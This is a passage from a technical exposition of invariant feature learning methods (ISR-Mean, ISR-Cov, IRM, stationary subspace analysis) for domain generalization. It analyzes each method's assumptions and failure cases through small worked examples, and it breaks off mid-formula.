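- If c is not zero, ERM will use the direction. Its mean stays at c in any new environment whose spurious mean lies in the affine span of the training means, for instance in a fifty-first country with yet another mixture of grass and sand. The classifier is then usually more accurate than the invariant predictor.
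- A new environment outside the affine span, such as cows on snow, can change the mean to anything. Reversing the spurious correlation turns c into −c, so a reversed environment is always outside the span if c is not zero.

A learner who knows d_c can see that something is wrong, because C has more than d_c zero eigenvalues. A learner who doesn't know d_c can't distinguish this case from one with two invariant features and one spurious feature, since both give two zero eigenvalues in three dimensions. The rank of C gives a partial check. If it equals E − 1, each environment after the first has added a new direction of variation, and the next may well add another. If it is lower, at least one environment added nothing new. This happens once the means span the whole spurious space, but it also happens with the fifty countries, so it is weak evidence of success.

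### Which directions IRM leaves instead

With E ≤ d_s and linearly independent spurious means, IRM and ISR-Mean both leave d_s + 1 − E spurious directions. Of these, d_s − E are perpendicular to all the spurious means and useless for prediction. The remaining direction is harmful, and it can differ between the two methods. ISR-Mean leaves a direction p for which p · μ_e is constant across environments, whereas IRM leaves one for which p · μ_e is proportional to σ_e². If the spurious variances are equal, these directions are the same, and both methods leave s_1 + s_2 in the two-environment example.

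If the second environment has a spurious variance of 2 and everything else stays the same, ISR-Mean still keeps s_1 + s_2, because it ignores variances. IRM would reject this combination because its best weight is 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second. IRM keeps s_1 + 2s_2 instead, which has mean 2 and variance 5 in the first environment and mean 4 and variance 10 in the second, so the ratio of mean to variance is the same in both. ISR-Mean rejects s_1 + 2s_2 because the means differ. ISR-Mean can therefore keep a spurious feature whose mean never changes, even when its variance changes a great deal and the class covariances could be used to reject it.

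### The 2022 and 2023 versions with too few environments

The 2022 paper always keeps the d_c eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. If E ≤ d_s, more than d_c eigenvalues are tied at zero, so this rule doesn't determine which eigenvectors to keep. The choice then depends on the numerical solver or on estimation noise.

In the two-environment example, the solver could return (1, 0, 0), which gives the optimal invariant predictor. It could equally well return (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which also has eigenvalue zero. The inner product of x with this vector is (s_1 + s_2)/√3, so the invariant feature cancels out and the resulting classifier uses only spurious features. Its training accuracy is higher than that of the invariant predictor, so the training data would not reveal the problem.

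In the main text of the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues changed the step to taking the d_s eigenvectors with the *largest* eigenvalues and computing their null space. They add that this is equivalent to the old rule if and only if E ≥ d_s + 1. But eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular, so the null space of the top d_s is always the span of the bottom d_c, and the new step, as printed, has the same ties as the old one. With two environments in the example, the top two eigenvectors are (0, 1, −1)/√2 and an arbitrary vector from the zero-eigenvalue plane.

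Wang and colleagues make the substantive change in the appendix with the proof, where they treat E ≤ d_s separately and recommend removing only the E − 1 directions with strictly positive eigenvalues. P′ then has d − (E − 1) rows instead of d_c. They justify this rule by saying it removes only the spurious dimensions that vary significantly across environments.

The recommendation is sound, but one formula in its justification is wrong in general. They write that the removed directions, expressed in terms of the hidden features, involve only z_s. In the example, the removed direction is (0, 1, −1), and its inner product with x is x_2 − x_3 = z_c + s_1 − s_2, which includes the invariant feature. The formula holds if the columns of A are orthogonal to those of B, as they are when R is an orthogonal matrix. The recommendation does not depend on this formula, because the removed directions always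 lie in the span of the columns of B. Every vector orthogonal to those columns is therefore kept, which preserves all of z_c.

Unlike the 2022 rule, the appendix rule gives the same answer every time and never loses invariant information. But it can't give the optimal invariant predictor if the surviving spurious directions predict the label. In the example it keeps x_1 and x_2 + x_3, and ERM on these two numbers predicts the sign of x_2 + x_3. ERM on the raw inputs and IRM find the same classifier with two environments, so ISR-Mean makes no difference here. This classifier fails badly when both correlations reverse.

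### An easier optimization problem

IRM chooses features and a classifier together, under a constraint that makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, any point between two allowed solutions is also allowed, and a method that only moves downhill can't get stuck above the minimum. The IRM constraint violates the first property even for scores that use only the invariant feature. In the small example, the scores 0 and 2x_1 (the optimal invariant predictor) both satisfy the constraint, but x_1, halfway between them, does not, because doubling it would lower the loss in every environment.

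The penalized version, IRMv1, turns this gap into a barrier. With λ = 100, its loss per environment is about 0.69 for scores near zero, 2.5 for 0.7x_1 and 0.36 for 2x_1. Gradient descent that starts near zero on this line stops at roughly 0.01x_1 instead of reaching the better solution. Lowering λ removes the barrier but also weakens the penalty for non-invariance, which fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' experience that IRM worked only after they tuned λ carefully.

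ISR-Mean avoids this problem by choosing the features and the classifier separately. It selects the features by averaging and an eigendecomposition, for which reliable exact solvers exist. It then fits a logistic regression on P′x, whose loss is convex in the weights and the intercept. Wang and colleagues count the resulting guarantee of *global convergence* among the main advantages over IRM. The whole procedure takes little more computation than ERM.

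The guarantee covers only the optimization. Logistic regression will find the best classifier on whatever features the eigendecomposition returns, and if these include s_1 + s_2, that classifier will use it.

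## ISR-Cov: recovery from class covariances

With only the first two environments of the small example, ISR-Mean can't rule out s_1 + s_2. ISR-Cov can if the spurious features vary more widely in one environment than in the other, because the class covariances then differ even along directions where the class means agree. In the linear Gaussian model, two such environments are enough, however many spurious dimensions there are.

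### The procedure

ISR-Cov needs the same inputs as ISR-Mean: labelled data from E environments and the number of invariant features, d_c. Wang and colleagues give these steps:

1. In each environment e, compute the d × d covariance matrix Σ_e of the inputs with label +1.
2. Pick two environments whose covariance matrices differ, and subtract one matrix from the other: ΔΣ = Σ_1 − Σ_2.
3. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of ΔΣ.
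4. Keep the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to zero in absolute value, and stack them as the rows of P′.
5. Fit the classifier as in ISR-Mean, by ERM on the transformed inputs P′x from both classes and all environments.

Step 4 uses absolute values because ΔΣ is a difference of two covariance matrices, so its eigenvalues can have either sign. If the second environment has the larger spurious variance, every spurious direction has a negative eigenvalue, and keeping the lowest eigenvalues would select those directions first. ISR-Mean doesn't need absolute values because its eigenvalues are never negative, so the smallest is also the closest to zero.

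### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 in Wang and colleagues' paper assumes unlimited data, an invertible mixing matrix and at least two environments with different spurious variances. It puts no condition on the spurious means, which may lie on one line or even be identical. Its conclusion matches that of Theorem 1, with ΔΣ in place of C.

1. With unlimited data, Σ_e equals σ_c² A Aᵀ + σ_e² B Bᵀ.
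2. The invariant part σ_c² A Aᵀ is the same in both environments, so it cancels, and ΔΣ = (σ_1² − σ_2²) B Bᵀ.
3. The number σ_1² − σ_2² is not zero, by assumption. B has d_s independent columns because R is invertible, so B Bᵀ has rank d_s. ΔΣ therefore has d_s nonzero eigenvalues and d − d_s = d_c zero ones.
4. If ΔΣ v = 0, then 0 = vᵀB Bᵀv = ‖Bᵀv‖², so Bᵀv = 0. Conversely, Bᵀv = 0 implies ΔΣ v = 0. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero thus span the null space of Bᵀ.
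5. The rest is the same as for ISR-Mean: P′x contains exactly the information in z_c, and ERM on it finds the optimal invariant predictor.

As with ISR-Mean, only the last step uses the Gaussian distribution. Step 1 requires the invariant and spurious features to be uncorrelated given the label, which ISR-Mean does not require.

### Two environments in the small example

Take the first two environments, with spurious means (2, 0) and (0, 2), and let the spurious variances be σ_1² = 1 and σ_2² = 4. The positive-class covariance matrices are then

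- Σ_1, with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1)
- Σ_2, with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 4)

The difference between the two covariance matrices is diag(0, −3, −3). With d_c = 1, ISR-Cov keeps the direction (1, 0, 0), so P′x = x_1 = z_c. The classifier is the same one ISR-Mean finds with three environments.

ISR-Cov works because the variance of the spurious features changes between environments while the variance of the invariant features stays the same. Wang and colleagues explain it by saying that hidden features vary more in some directions than in others, but a difference within one environment isn't necessary. In the first environment, every hidden feature has variance 1, so the variance is the same in every direction.

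IRM still fails on these two environments. The score z_c + (2/17)(s_1 + 4s_2) meets IRM's constraint in both and is 86.7% accurate in the first and 91.8% in the second, so IRM ranks it above the invariant predictor. In a new environment with spurious mean (−2, −2) and spurious variance 1, the same score is 43.7% accurate. Rosenfeld and colleagues' lower bound therefore holds on the same data on which ISR-Cov succeeds. The bound applies only to the IRM objective, which gives one equation per environment for the d_s spurious weights. ISR-Cov compares whole covariance matrices, and the spurious part of their difference ΔΣ has three separate entries in this example and d_s(d_s + 1)/2 in general.

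### Why one environment is never enough

Wang and colleagues note that any algorithm needs at least two environments, because a single one gives no way to distinguish invariant from spurious features. Even if z_c and z_s have different variances, the unknown mixing matrix keeps that environment's covariance matrix from revealing which features are which.

Suppose there is one training environment, and let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of its positive class. For any orthogonal matrix Q, define R′ = Σ^{1/2} Q and treat z′ = R′⁻¹x as the hidden features. Given the label, z′ is Gaussian with mean y R′⁻¹m and variance 1 in every direction, as the linear Gaussian model requires. The distribution of inputs and labels is unchanged. But the first d_c coordinates of z′ are now the invariant features, and a suitable Q can make these any d_c independent linear features of x. All these models fit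 the data equally well but have different optimal invariant predictors. IRM has the same difficulty because, as Rosenfeld and colleagues remark, every featurizer meets its constraint when E = 1.

The argument assumes the learner knows only that R is invertible. If R were orthogonal, Σ would have the eigenvalue σ_c² in d_c directions and σ_e² in the other d_s. One environment would then be enough for a learner who knew R was orthogonal, if the two variances differed and d_c was not equal to d_s.

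### When some spurious variances stay the same

Two environments can be enough for a thousand spurious dimensions because, in this model, each environment has a single spurious variance σ_e² that applies in every spurious direction. Few real environments differ so uniformly. For example, if cow photographs from one country had four times the variance in ground colour of those from another, the model would also require four times the variance in lighting and in camera height.

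Suppose instead that the spurious features have an arbitrary covariance matrix S_e in environment e. Theorem 2 doesn't cover this case, and what follows is a derivation from the model, not a published theorem. The invariant part still cancels, which leaves

ΔΣ = B (S_1 − S_2) Bᵀ.

Because B has independent columns, ΔΣ v = 0 exactly when (S_1 − S_2) Bᵀv = 0. If S_1 − S_2 has rank r, these vectors v form a space of dimension d_c + (d_s − r), so d_s − r spurious directions remain. When the spurious features have equal variances within each environment, S_1 − S_2 is a multiple of the identity matrix, so r = d_s whenever the variance changes between environments.

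The table applies this to the small example. In the first environment, s_1 and s_2 always have variance 1 and covariance 0.

| Variances of s_1 and s_2 in the second environment | Their covariance | Eigenvalues of ΔΣ | Inputs free of any detected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0, −3, −3 | x_1 |
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 0, −1, −3 | x_1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 | x_1 |
| 4 and 1 | 0 | 0, 0, −3 | x_1, x_3 |
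| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | x_1, x_2, x_3 |

ISR-Cov can succeed without equal variances, as the second row shows. In the third row, neither spurious variance changes, but a change in the covariance between the spurious features is enough. The proof requires r = d_s, and equal variances are the simplest way to guarantee it.

The fourth row has spurious variances (1, 1) in one environment and (4, 1) in the other. This gives ΔΣ = diag(0, −3, 0), so s_2 = x_3 has the same zero eigenvalue as the invariant feature. With d_c = 1, step 4 must break a tie and may return x_1, x_3 or any mixture of them. If the learner keeps both, ERM with squared loss predicts the sign of 2x_1 + x_3. This classifier is 81.4% accurate in the first environment and 96.3% in the second, which is better on average than the invariant predictor, but it is only 50% accurate where s_2 has mean −2.

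More environments can make up for a low rank. Compare each of the other E − 1 environments with the first, and suppose that each difference S_1 − S_e has rank at most r. Together these differences can rule out at most (E − 1)r spurious directions, so recovery requires (E − 1)r ≥ d_s, or

E ≥ ⌈d_s/r⌉ + 1.

Pairs that leave out the first environment add no information, since S_2 − S_3 is the difference of two matrices already on the list. If r = d_s, the formula gives 2, as in Theorem 2, and if r = 1, it gives d_s + 1, the same as for ISR-Mean. With twenty spurious dimensions and r = 5, it gives 5. These numbers are minimums, and a learner reaches them only if different environments change different directions. In the fourth row of the table, a third environment with variances (1, 4) would be enough.

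When countries differ only in the share of cow photographs taken on grass, r = 1. Suppose the backgrounds scatter in the same way around a typical grass background g and a typical sand background s, and a fraction p of the photographs show grass. The background covariance is then a fixed matrix plus p(1 − p)(g − s)(g − s)ᵀ. For two countries with 80% and 90% grass, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and 0.09, so ΔΣ has rank one. Further countries change the covariance only along g − s, which is also the only direction in which the class means move. Even with fifty countries, either procedure therefore detects only one of the twenty spurious directions.

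The minimum number of environments applies when the learner uses only class covariances, but a learner can also use the class means. When the variances are (1, 1) and (4, 1), the class means of the two environments are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2), which differ along x_3. If the learner keeps only directions in which neither the mean nor the covariance changes, only (1, 0, 0) remains. Each additional environment can then rule out up to r + 1 spurious directions instead of r.

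### When only the means move

If every environment has the same spurious covariance, ΔΣ is zero for every pair and gives ISR-Cov no information about which features are invariant. Adding more such environments doesn't help. Moving the spurious means further apart, even to (200, 0) and (0, 200), doesn't help either, because each class covariance measures the spread around its own environment's mean. ISR-Cov therefore fails on the original version of the small example, where all variances equal 1, but ISR-Mean solves it with three environments.

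This failure is easy to miss because two covariance matrices estimated from samples always differ a little, so step 2 still finds a pair to subtract. ISR-Cov then returns d_c directions that depend only on sampling noise, and logistic regression fits a classifier to them as usual. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in a synthetic benchmark that fixes σ_e at 0.1 in every environment, so they created a variant with σ_e drawn between 0.1 and 0.3 to test ISR-Cov properly.

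Conversely, the spurious means can be the same in every environment while the covariances change, which leaves ISR-Mean no variation to use. Chen and colleagues built an image dataset of this kind from handwritten digits. They added a row of 28 noise pixels to each image and divided the images into twelve environments. The mean of the noise depended on the digit but not on the environment, while its covariance was different in each environment. In the test images, the noise was unrelated to the digit.

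A nonlinear three-layer network trained by ERM reached 56.0% accuracy on the test images, and IRM reached 56.1%. CORAL, a training method that penalizes differences in feature means and covariances between environments, reached 65.2% when applied to the last layer and 77.9% when applied to every layer. The training environments differed only in the covariance of the noise, so the improvement must come from those differences. The figures are probably too high, since Chen and colleagues chose the penalty strengths and learning rates that gave the highest test accuracy. Unlike ISR-Cov, CORAL trains the features and the classifier together.

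### Averaging over many pairs

With real data, the gap between σ_1² and σ_2² may be too small to distinguish from noise. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a more robust version of ISR-Cov, which they use in their experiments. It runs steps 1 to 4 on many pairs of environments, up to all E(E − 1)/2 of them. Each pair gives a d_c-dimensional subspace, and the *flag mean* combines these subspaces into one.

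The flag mean is an average for subspaces. When a vector of length 1 is projected onto a subspace, the squared length of the projection is 1 if the vector lies in the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The flag mean starts with the vector for which this squared length, averaged over the subspaces, is highest. It then repeatedly adds the best vector perpendicular to those already chosen, until it has d_c vectors. These are the d_c eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of (1/N) Σ_i P_iᵀP_i, where P_i is the matrix P′ from pair i and N is the number of pairs.

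If the spurious variance is equal in all directions, averaging over pairs with the flag mean is a sensible way to reduce noise. Every ΔΣ is then a multiple of the same matrix B Bᵀ, so all pairs estimate the same subspace. Averaging reduces noise less than it would if the pairs were independent, because ten environments give 45 pairs but only ten independent covariance matrices. The flag mean also gives a pair with a tiny variance gap as much weight as a pair with a large one.

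Different pairs of environments can miss different directions. Suppose that three environments have spurious variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Environments 1 and 2 then miss s_2, environments 1 and 3 miss s_1, and environments 2 and 3 miss neither. Whether the flag mean over these pairs recovers x_1 depends on how many directions each pair contributes.

Averaging works if each pair contributes all its zero-eigenvalue directions. The direction of x_1 lies in all three subspaces and has an average of 1, while the directions of x_2 and x_3 each lie in only one and have an average of 1/3. In general, an invariant direction has an average of 1, and a spurious direction does only if it lies in every pair's subspace.

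In Wang and colleagues' version, however, each pair contributes exactly d_c directions, and here d_c = 1. Two of the three pairs have tied directions, so they might return (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (1, 1, 0)/√2, while the third returns (1, 0, 0). The flag mean of these three is proportional to (1, 0.28, 0.28), which gives the feature 1.28z_c + 0.28s_1 + 0.28s_2. Averaging dilutes the spurious features but does not remove them. In a worse case, the pairs can return (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which leaves the flag mean completely undetermined.

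Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper contains a better way to combine partial results, although they use it for a different purpose. Their procedure for more than two classes collects the directions that each class rules out and removes them all together. Applied to the three pairs above, it would remove (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and leave x_1. The learner would have to decide which eigenvalues are far enough from zero to count, which is difficult with noisy data. Also, no way of combining pairs can detect a direction whose variance doesn't change in any of them.

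### The two-environment algorithm of Chen and colleagues

Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that, while finishing their paper, they noticed an algorithm similar to ISR-Cov in the appendix of the second version of Chen and colleagues' *Iterative Feature Matching*, dated 22 November 2021. That algorithm also subtracts the positive-class covariances of two environments and discards the d_s directions in which the difference is nonzero. Instead of then training a classifier, it computes the weights directly as Σ′†μ′, where μ′ and Σ′ are the mean and covariance of the positive class after the projection, and † is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions it doesn't send to zero. In the small example this gives the weights (1, 0, 0), the same classifier as ISR-Cov.

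The formula uses only positive examples, so it relies on the negative class being a mirror image of the positive one. The logistic regression in ISR-Cov uses both classes and fits an intercept, so it can also handle classes whose means are not opposite.

Wang and colleagues describe the assumptions behind Chen and colleagues' algorithm as stricter than their own, which is hard to defend for the spurious covariances. Wang and colleagues require S_e = σ_e² I, whereas Chen and colleagues allow an arbitrary matrix plus a random part G_e G_eᵀ, where G_e has independent standard Gaussian entries. In Chen and colleagues' model, the spurious features can be correlated and have unequal variances, and the invariant features can have any nonsingular covariance matrix.

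Chen and colleagues also require randomness, which makes S_1 − S_2 invertible with probability one because its determinant is a polynomial in the random entries and is not zero everywhere. Neither model contains the other, since exactly equal variances have probability zero under Chen and colleagues' assumption. Both guarantee r = d_s, which is all either recovery proof requires. The case of variances (1, 1) and (4, 1) also has probability zero in the random model, though real environments may come close to it.

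Wang and colleagues present the idea as a main result, but in the 2022 conference version of their paper, Chen and colleagues call their own algorithm "extremely brittle". They say it depends on very specific aspects of the data model, such as Gaussianity, and can't be extended to other settings. They prefer their iterative method, which needs more environments but resembles methods already used to train neural networks.

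The criticism that ISR-Cov is brittle is fair, mainly because it accepts a feature only if the feature's covariance with every input coordinate is the same across environments. Chen and colleagues' iterative method is less strict, requiring only that the selected features' second moments with each other match across environments. The Gaussian assumption matters less, because finding the subspace takes only covariances.

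ISR-Cov can use fewer environments because its test is stricter. If the spurious features s_1 and s_2 have means (2, 0) and variances (4, 1) in one environment, and means (0, 2) and variances (1, 4) in the other, then s_1 + s_2 has mean 2 and variance 5 in both. The sum therefore passes the matching test. ISR-Cov rejects it because the sum's covariance with s_1 falls from 4 to 1.

The same strictness can make ISR-Cov reject a truly invariant feature. Suppose s_1 again has variances 1 and 4, but z_c and s_1 have a covariance of 1 instead of 0 in the second environment. The distribution of z_c given the label hasn't changed, so x_1 still passes the matching test, and ISR-Mean with enough environments would still recover it. But ΔΣ no longer has a zero eigenvalue. The one closest to zero is −0.19, and its eigenvector gives the feature x_1 − 0.19x_2, which equals 0.81z_c − 0.19s_1.

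## Which assumptions to check, and how to choose between the two

ISR-Mean fails when the spurious means don't span the spurious space, and ISR-Cov fails when the spurious variances don't change enough. Both theorems also make assumptions about the invariant features, the labels and the mixing, and real data can violate these just as easily. Let m_e and T_e be the class mean and class covariance of the invariant features in environment e. Let S_e be the class covariance of the spurious features, and K_e the matrix of covariances between invariant and spurious features, given the label. The positive class then has

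mean of x = A m_e + B μ_e

covariance of x = A T_e Aᵀ + A K_e Bᵀ + B K_eᵀ Aᵀ + B S_e Bᵀ.

ISR-Mean needs m_e to be the same in every environment, and ISR-Cov needs T_e and K_e to be the same. Both are easy to check with the negative class, because neither procedure uses it to find the subspace. If the recovered features are invariant, the negative class should also have the same mean and covariance along them in every environment.

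### The invariant class mean moves

Suppose in the third environment of the small example z_c is higher by 1 for both classes, perhaps because that country has larger breeds of cow and camel. The positive-class means are now (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 0). ISR-Mean still finds exactly one zero eigenvalue, but its eigenvector now points along (1, 1, 1). The corresponding feature is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 2z_c + s_1 + s_2, which has mean 4 in all three environments. Predicting the label from its sign gives 94.9% accuracy in the first environment and 20.7% in a new one with spurious mean (−2, −2).

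The eigenvalues give no warning because three points always lie on a plane. In general, d_s + 1 class means always leave at least d_c zero eigenvalues, whether or not the model is true. Theorem 1's minimum number of environments is therefore too small to test the theorem's own assumptions. One more environment can reveal the problem. If the learner has the three original environments plus the shifted one, the smallest eigenvalue of C is 0.16 instead of 0. The negative class reveals it even without a fourth environment, since its means along (1, 1, 1) are −4, −4 and 0. (If the negative class had moved to −2, as a mirror image of the positive one, this check would have found nothing.)

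ISR-Cov measures spread around each environment's own mean, so the shift doesn't change its matrix. If the spurious variances differ, it returns x_1 as before. But a classifier with a threshold at zero is 73.9% accurate in the shifted environment, compared with 84.1% in the others. Whether keeping z_c is better than discarding it depends on how far its mean could move in future environments, which the training data don't show.

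A feature can be reliable even if its class means change across environments. For example, in an environment where 73.1% of the labels are positive, z_c could have variance 1 and mean 1.5 for the positive class and −0.5 for the negative class. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are then 2z_c, as in the original environments. IRM would accept z_c because the best classifier on it hasn't changed, but ISR-Mean would reject it because the positive-class mean went from 1 to 1.5. This pattern is natural when the feature causes the label and environments differ in how common each value of the feature is. Anyone who expects this kind of variation should be wary of ISR-Mean.

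### The invariant covariance changes

When T_e changes between environments, ISR-Cov can fail where ISR-Mean works. For example, if the variance of z_c also rises from 1 to 2 in the two environments where ISR-Cov succeeded, with spurious variances 1 and 4, the eigenvalues of ΔΣ become −0.70, −3 and −4.30. None is zero, so ISR-Cov keeps the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is closest to zero, which gives the feature 0.70z_c − 0.30s_1. The sign of this feature predicts the label with 55% accuracy in the first environment and 73% in the second, worse than x_1 in both. If the invariant variance had changed much more than the spurious one, ISR-Cov would have chosen a mostly spurious direction.

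ISR-Mean doesn't use covariances, so with enough environments it still returns x_1. But the best classifier on x_1 changes, because its weight 2μ_c/σ_c² falls from 2 to 1 when the variance rises from 1 to 2. With one invariant feature and balanced classes, using a weight fitted to a different variance only makes the predicted probabilities too confident or too cautious. With several invariant features, the decision boundary can also change. If two invariant features have class mean 1 and their variances go from (1, 1) to (4, 1), the best weights go from (2, 2) to (0.5, 2). No single linear classifier is then optimal in every environment, so there is no "optimal invariant predictor", even though ISR-Mean found the right subspace.

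### The correlation between invariant and spurious features changes

The last example in the discussion of ISR-Cov was a case of this. A correlation between z_c and z_s does no harm by itself, because a constant K_e cancels in ΔΣ just as a constant T_e does. A changing K_e leaves the term A ΔK Bᵀ + B ΔKᵀ Aᵀ, where ΔK is the change. For a direction v that is free of spurious features (Bᵀv = 0), this gives

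vᵀ ΔΣ v = 0, but ΔΣ v = B ΔKᵀ Aᵀ v, which is generally not zero.

The variance along v is the same in both environments, yet v is no longer an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, so ISR-Cov rejects it.

When K_e changes and T_e doesn't, ΔΣ must have eigenvalues of both signs, because vᵀMv = 0 implies Mv = 0 for any symmetric matrix M whose eigenvalues are all zero or positive, or all zero or negative. For example, if the spurious variances rise from 1 to 4 and the covariance of z_c with s_1 rises from 0 to 1, subtracting the first covariance matrix from the second gives a matrix with eigenvalues 5.19, 3 and −0.19. In Wang and colleagues' model, all nonzero eigenvalues have the same sign as σ_1² − σ_2², so mixed signs show that the model is wrong. They don't show which assumption fails, because they also occur when one spurious variance rises while another falls, which ISR-Cov can handle.

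ISR-Mean is unaffected, because neither the class means nor the best classifier on z_c alone depends on K_e. Changes in correlation occur in practice. *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis* (Blythe, von Bünau and colleagues, 2011) reports one between stable and unstable signals in industrial fault-monitoring data.

### Label frequencies change

Both procedures find the subspace using data from one class, so the share of positive labels doesn't affect it. That share affects only the intercept of the final classifier. If η_e is the share of positives in environment e and the environments are equally large, ERM on the pooled data learns the intercept log(η̄/(1 − η̄)), where η̄ is the average of the η_e.

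In the small example, suppose the shares of positives in the three environments are 50%, 50% and 90%. The average is 63.3%, so the classifier scores an input as 2x_1 + 0.55. Its accuracy is 83.2% in the balanced environments, where the best possible accuracy using x_1 is 84.1%, and 88.5% in the third, where the best possible is 93.0%. In a new environment with 10% positives, it reaches 78.0% instead of 93.0%. The symptom of this problem is that the classifier predicts too many positives in some environments and too few in others. A learner who knows the label frequency η of the new environment can fix this without retraining by replacing the intercept with log(η/(1 − η)).

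Huh and Baidya's MRI needs constant label frequencies because its practical version pools both classes into one average, which can depend on the label frequency unless the two class means are exact opposites.

One of Wang and colleagues' synthetic benchmarks varies the label frequencies, with 30%, 50% and 70% positives in the first three environments. Both ISR procedures matched the optimal invariant predictor on it with only a few environments. This is weak evidence about the intercept, because the label is the sign of the sum of the invariant features, and the classes are so well separated along those features that a misplaced threshold barely affects accuracy.

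### The data are not Gaussian

The same benchmark also departs from the Gaussian model. Within the positive class, the spurious features form two clouds, one around +1 and one around −1, and the first cloud holds 95%, 97% or 99% of the examples, depending on the environment. This doesn't prevent either procedure from finding the subspace, because both need only means or covariances to do so.

The claim of optimality needs more assumptions than recovering z_c does. Suppose z_c is normal around 0 for the negative class, and an equal mixture of normals around −2 and +2 for the positive class, all with variance 1. The class mean of z_c is 0 in every environment, so ISR-Mean can recover it. But logistic regression gives z_c a weight of zero, because the two classes have the same mean. A classifier that predicts +1 when |x_1| exceeds 1.34 is 78% accurate. When the data aren't Gaussian, it therefore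 makes sense to fit a flexible classifier in step 5. It is as safe as a linear one if P′x contains only z_c, but it can make more use of any spurious direction that remains.

A second problem, which no classifier can fix, is that a spurious feature's distribution can change between environments while its mean and variance stay the same. Suppose the feature equals 0 or 2 with equal probability in one environment, and −1 with probability 20% or 1.5 with probability 80% in another. Its mean and variance are 1 in both, so ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov both treat it as invariant. Its third central moment, which measures skew, is 0 in the first environment and −1.5 in the second. Panknin, von Bünau and colleagues study such changes in time series in *Higher order stationary subspace analysis*.

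### Nonlinear mixing

If the input is a nonlinear function of the hidden features, neither theorem applies. Both proofs depend on the fact that a linear map carries the mean and covariance of z directly to the mean and covariance of x. The failure needn't be visible. Replace the mixing in the small example with

x = (z_c + s_1², s_1, s_2).

This is still invertible, since z_c = x_1 − x_2², but no linear function of x isolates z_c. With the original spurious means and all variances 1, the positive-class means are (6, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0). ISR-Mean correctly finds one zero eigenvalue, but it returns x_1 − 2x_2 = z_c + s_1² − 2s_1, which still depends on the spurious s_1. This feature has mean 2 for the positive class in every environment, but its means for the negative class are 8, 0 and 0, so the check described earlier detects the error.

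ISR-Cov does worse. In the linear version of these environments, ΔΣ is zero because the variances never change. In the nonlinear version, the variance of s_1² depends on the mean of s_1, and ΔΣ for the first two environments has eigenvalues 16.94, −0.94 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction x_3 = s_2, so ISR-Cov returns a purely spurious feature. The only hint of this failure is that the other two eigenvalues have opposite signs.

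These examples might suggest switching to IRM, which puts no restriction on the form of the featurizer. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues is a strong argument against relying on it. They allow any invertible mixing and construct a featurizer that passes IRM's test almost perfectly but fails in new environments:

1. Draw a ball around each training environment's spurious mean, and another around its mirror image for the negative class, large enough to contain nearly all training examples.
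2. For inputs whose spurious features fall inside a ball, output only z_c, exactly as the optimal invariant predictor requires.
3. For all other inputs, output z_c and z_s together, and let the ERM classifier use both.

The theorem has a free parameter ε > 1 that sets the size of the balls. With all spurious variances equal to 1, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

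For d_s = 500 and ε = 1.5, p is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, or one example in six million. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to p², up to a factor that grows with d_s and the size of the spurious means. The constructed predictor has a lower loss than the invariant one on the few examples outside the balls, so it will often have a lower objective value when d_s is large.

If a test environment's spurious mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_s away from every training mean and its mirror image, the predictor agrees with ERM on all but a fraction q = (2E/(√π δ)) exp(−δ²) of that environment's examples. With ten training environments (E = 10) and δ = 3, q is below 0.05%. If the new mean also reverses the training correlations strongly enough, and the pooled classifier was reasonably good in each training environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% − q.

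Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM then offers no real improvement over ERM unless the training environments roughly cover all the environments that could occur, in which case ERM would do well anyway. The theorem shows that a bad predictor exists and that the objective doesn't exclude it, but not that gradient descent on a neural network would find such an odd function, which switches behaviour at the edge of a ball. Huh and Baidya report near-optimal results for MRI on some nonlinear image problems, though not on the wildlife photographs. ISR can't produce the ball construction because it considers only linear features, but this restriction also makes it fail on mixings as simple as the one above.

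### Stationary subspace analysis

Time-series researchers met several of these problems before ISR existed. Von Bünau and colleagues introduced stationary subspace analysis (SSA), the time-series counterpart of ISR, in *Finding Stationary Subspaces in Multivariate Time Series* (2009). One of the first applications of SSA was to recordings for brain-computer interfaces. *Stationary subspace analysis* proposes making other methods more robust by restricting them to the stationary part of the data, which is also the idea behind step 5 of ISR.

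The standard algorithm, as Blythe and colleagues describe it, starts from the mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i of each of N segments. It first shifts and rescales the data so that the average mean is 0 and the average covariance is the identity. It then looks for a matrix P with perpendicular rows of length 1 that minimizes

Σ_i (−log det(P Σ_i Pᵀ) + ‖P μ_i‖²).

Up to constants, this is the total Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between each segment and the average segment, if both are Gaussian after projection. With labelled data, a learner can treat the positive examples of each environment as one segment. Ignoring the labels would be risky, because if the share of positives goes from 50% to 90%, the overall mean of z_c moves from 0 to 0.8, and SSA would discard z_c.

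SSA requires PΣ_iPᵀ to stay constant, where ISR-Cov requires the whole of Σ_iPᵀ to stay constant. It therefore tolerates a changing correlation between invariant and spurious features. The price is a larger number of environments. According to a theorem in *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions*, the first two moments identify the subspace if there are at least

E ≥ (d_s + 1)/2 + 1

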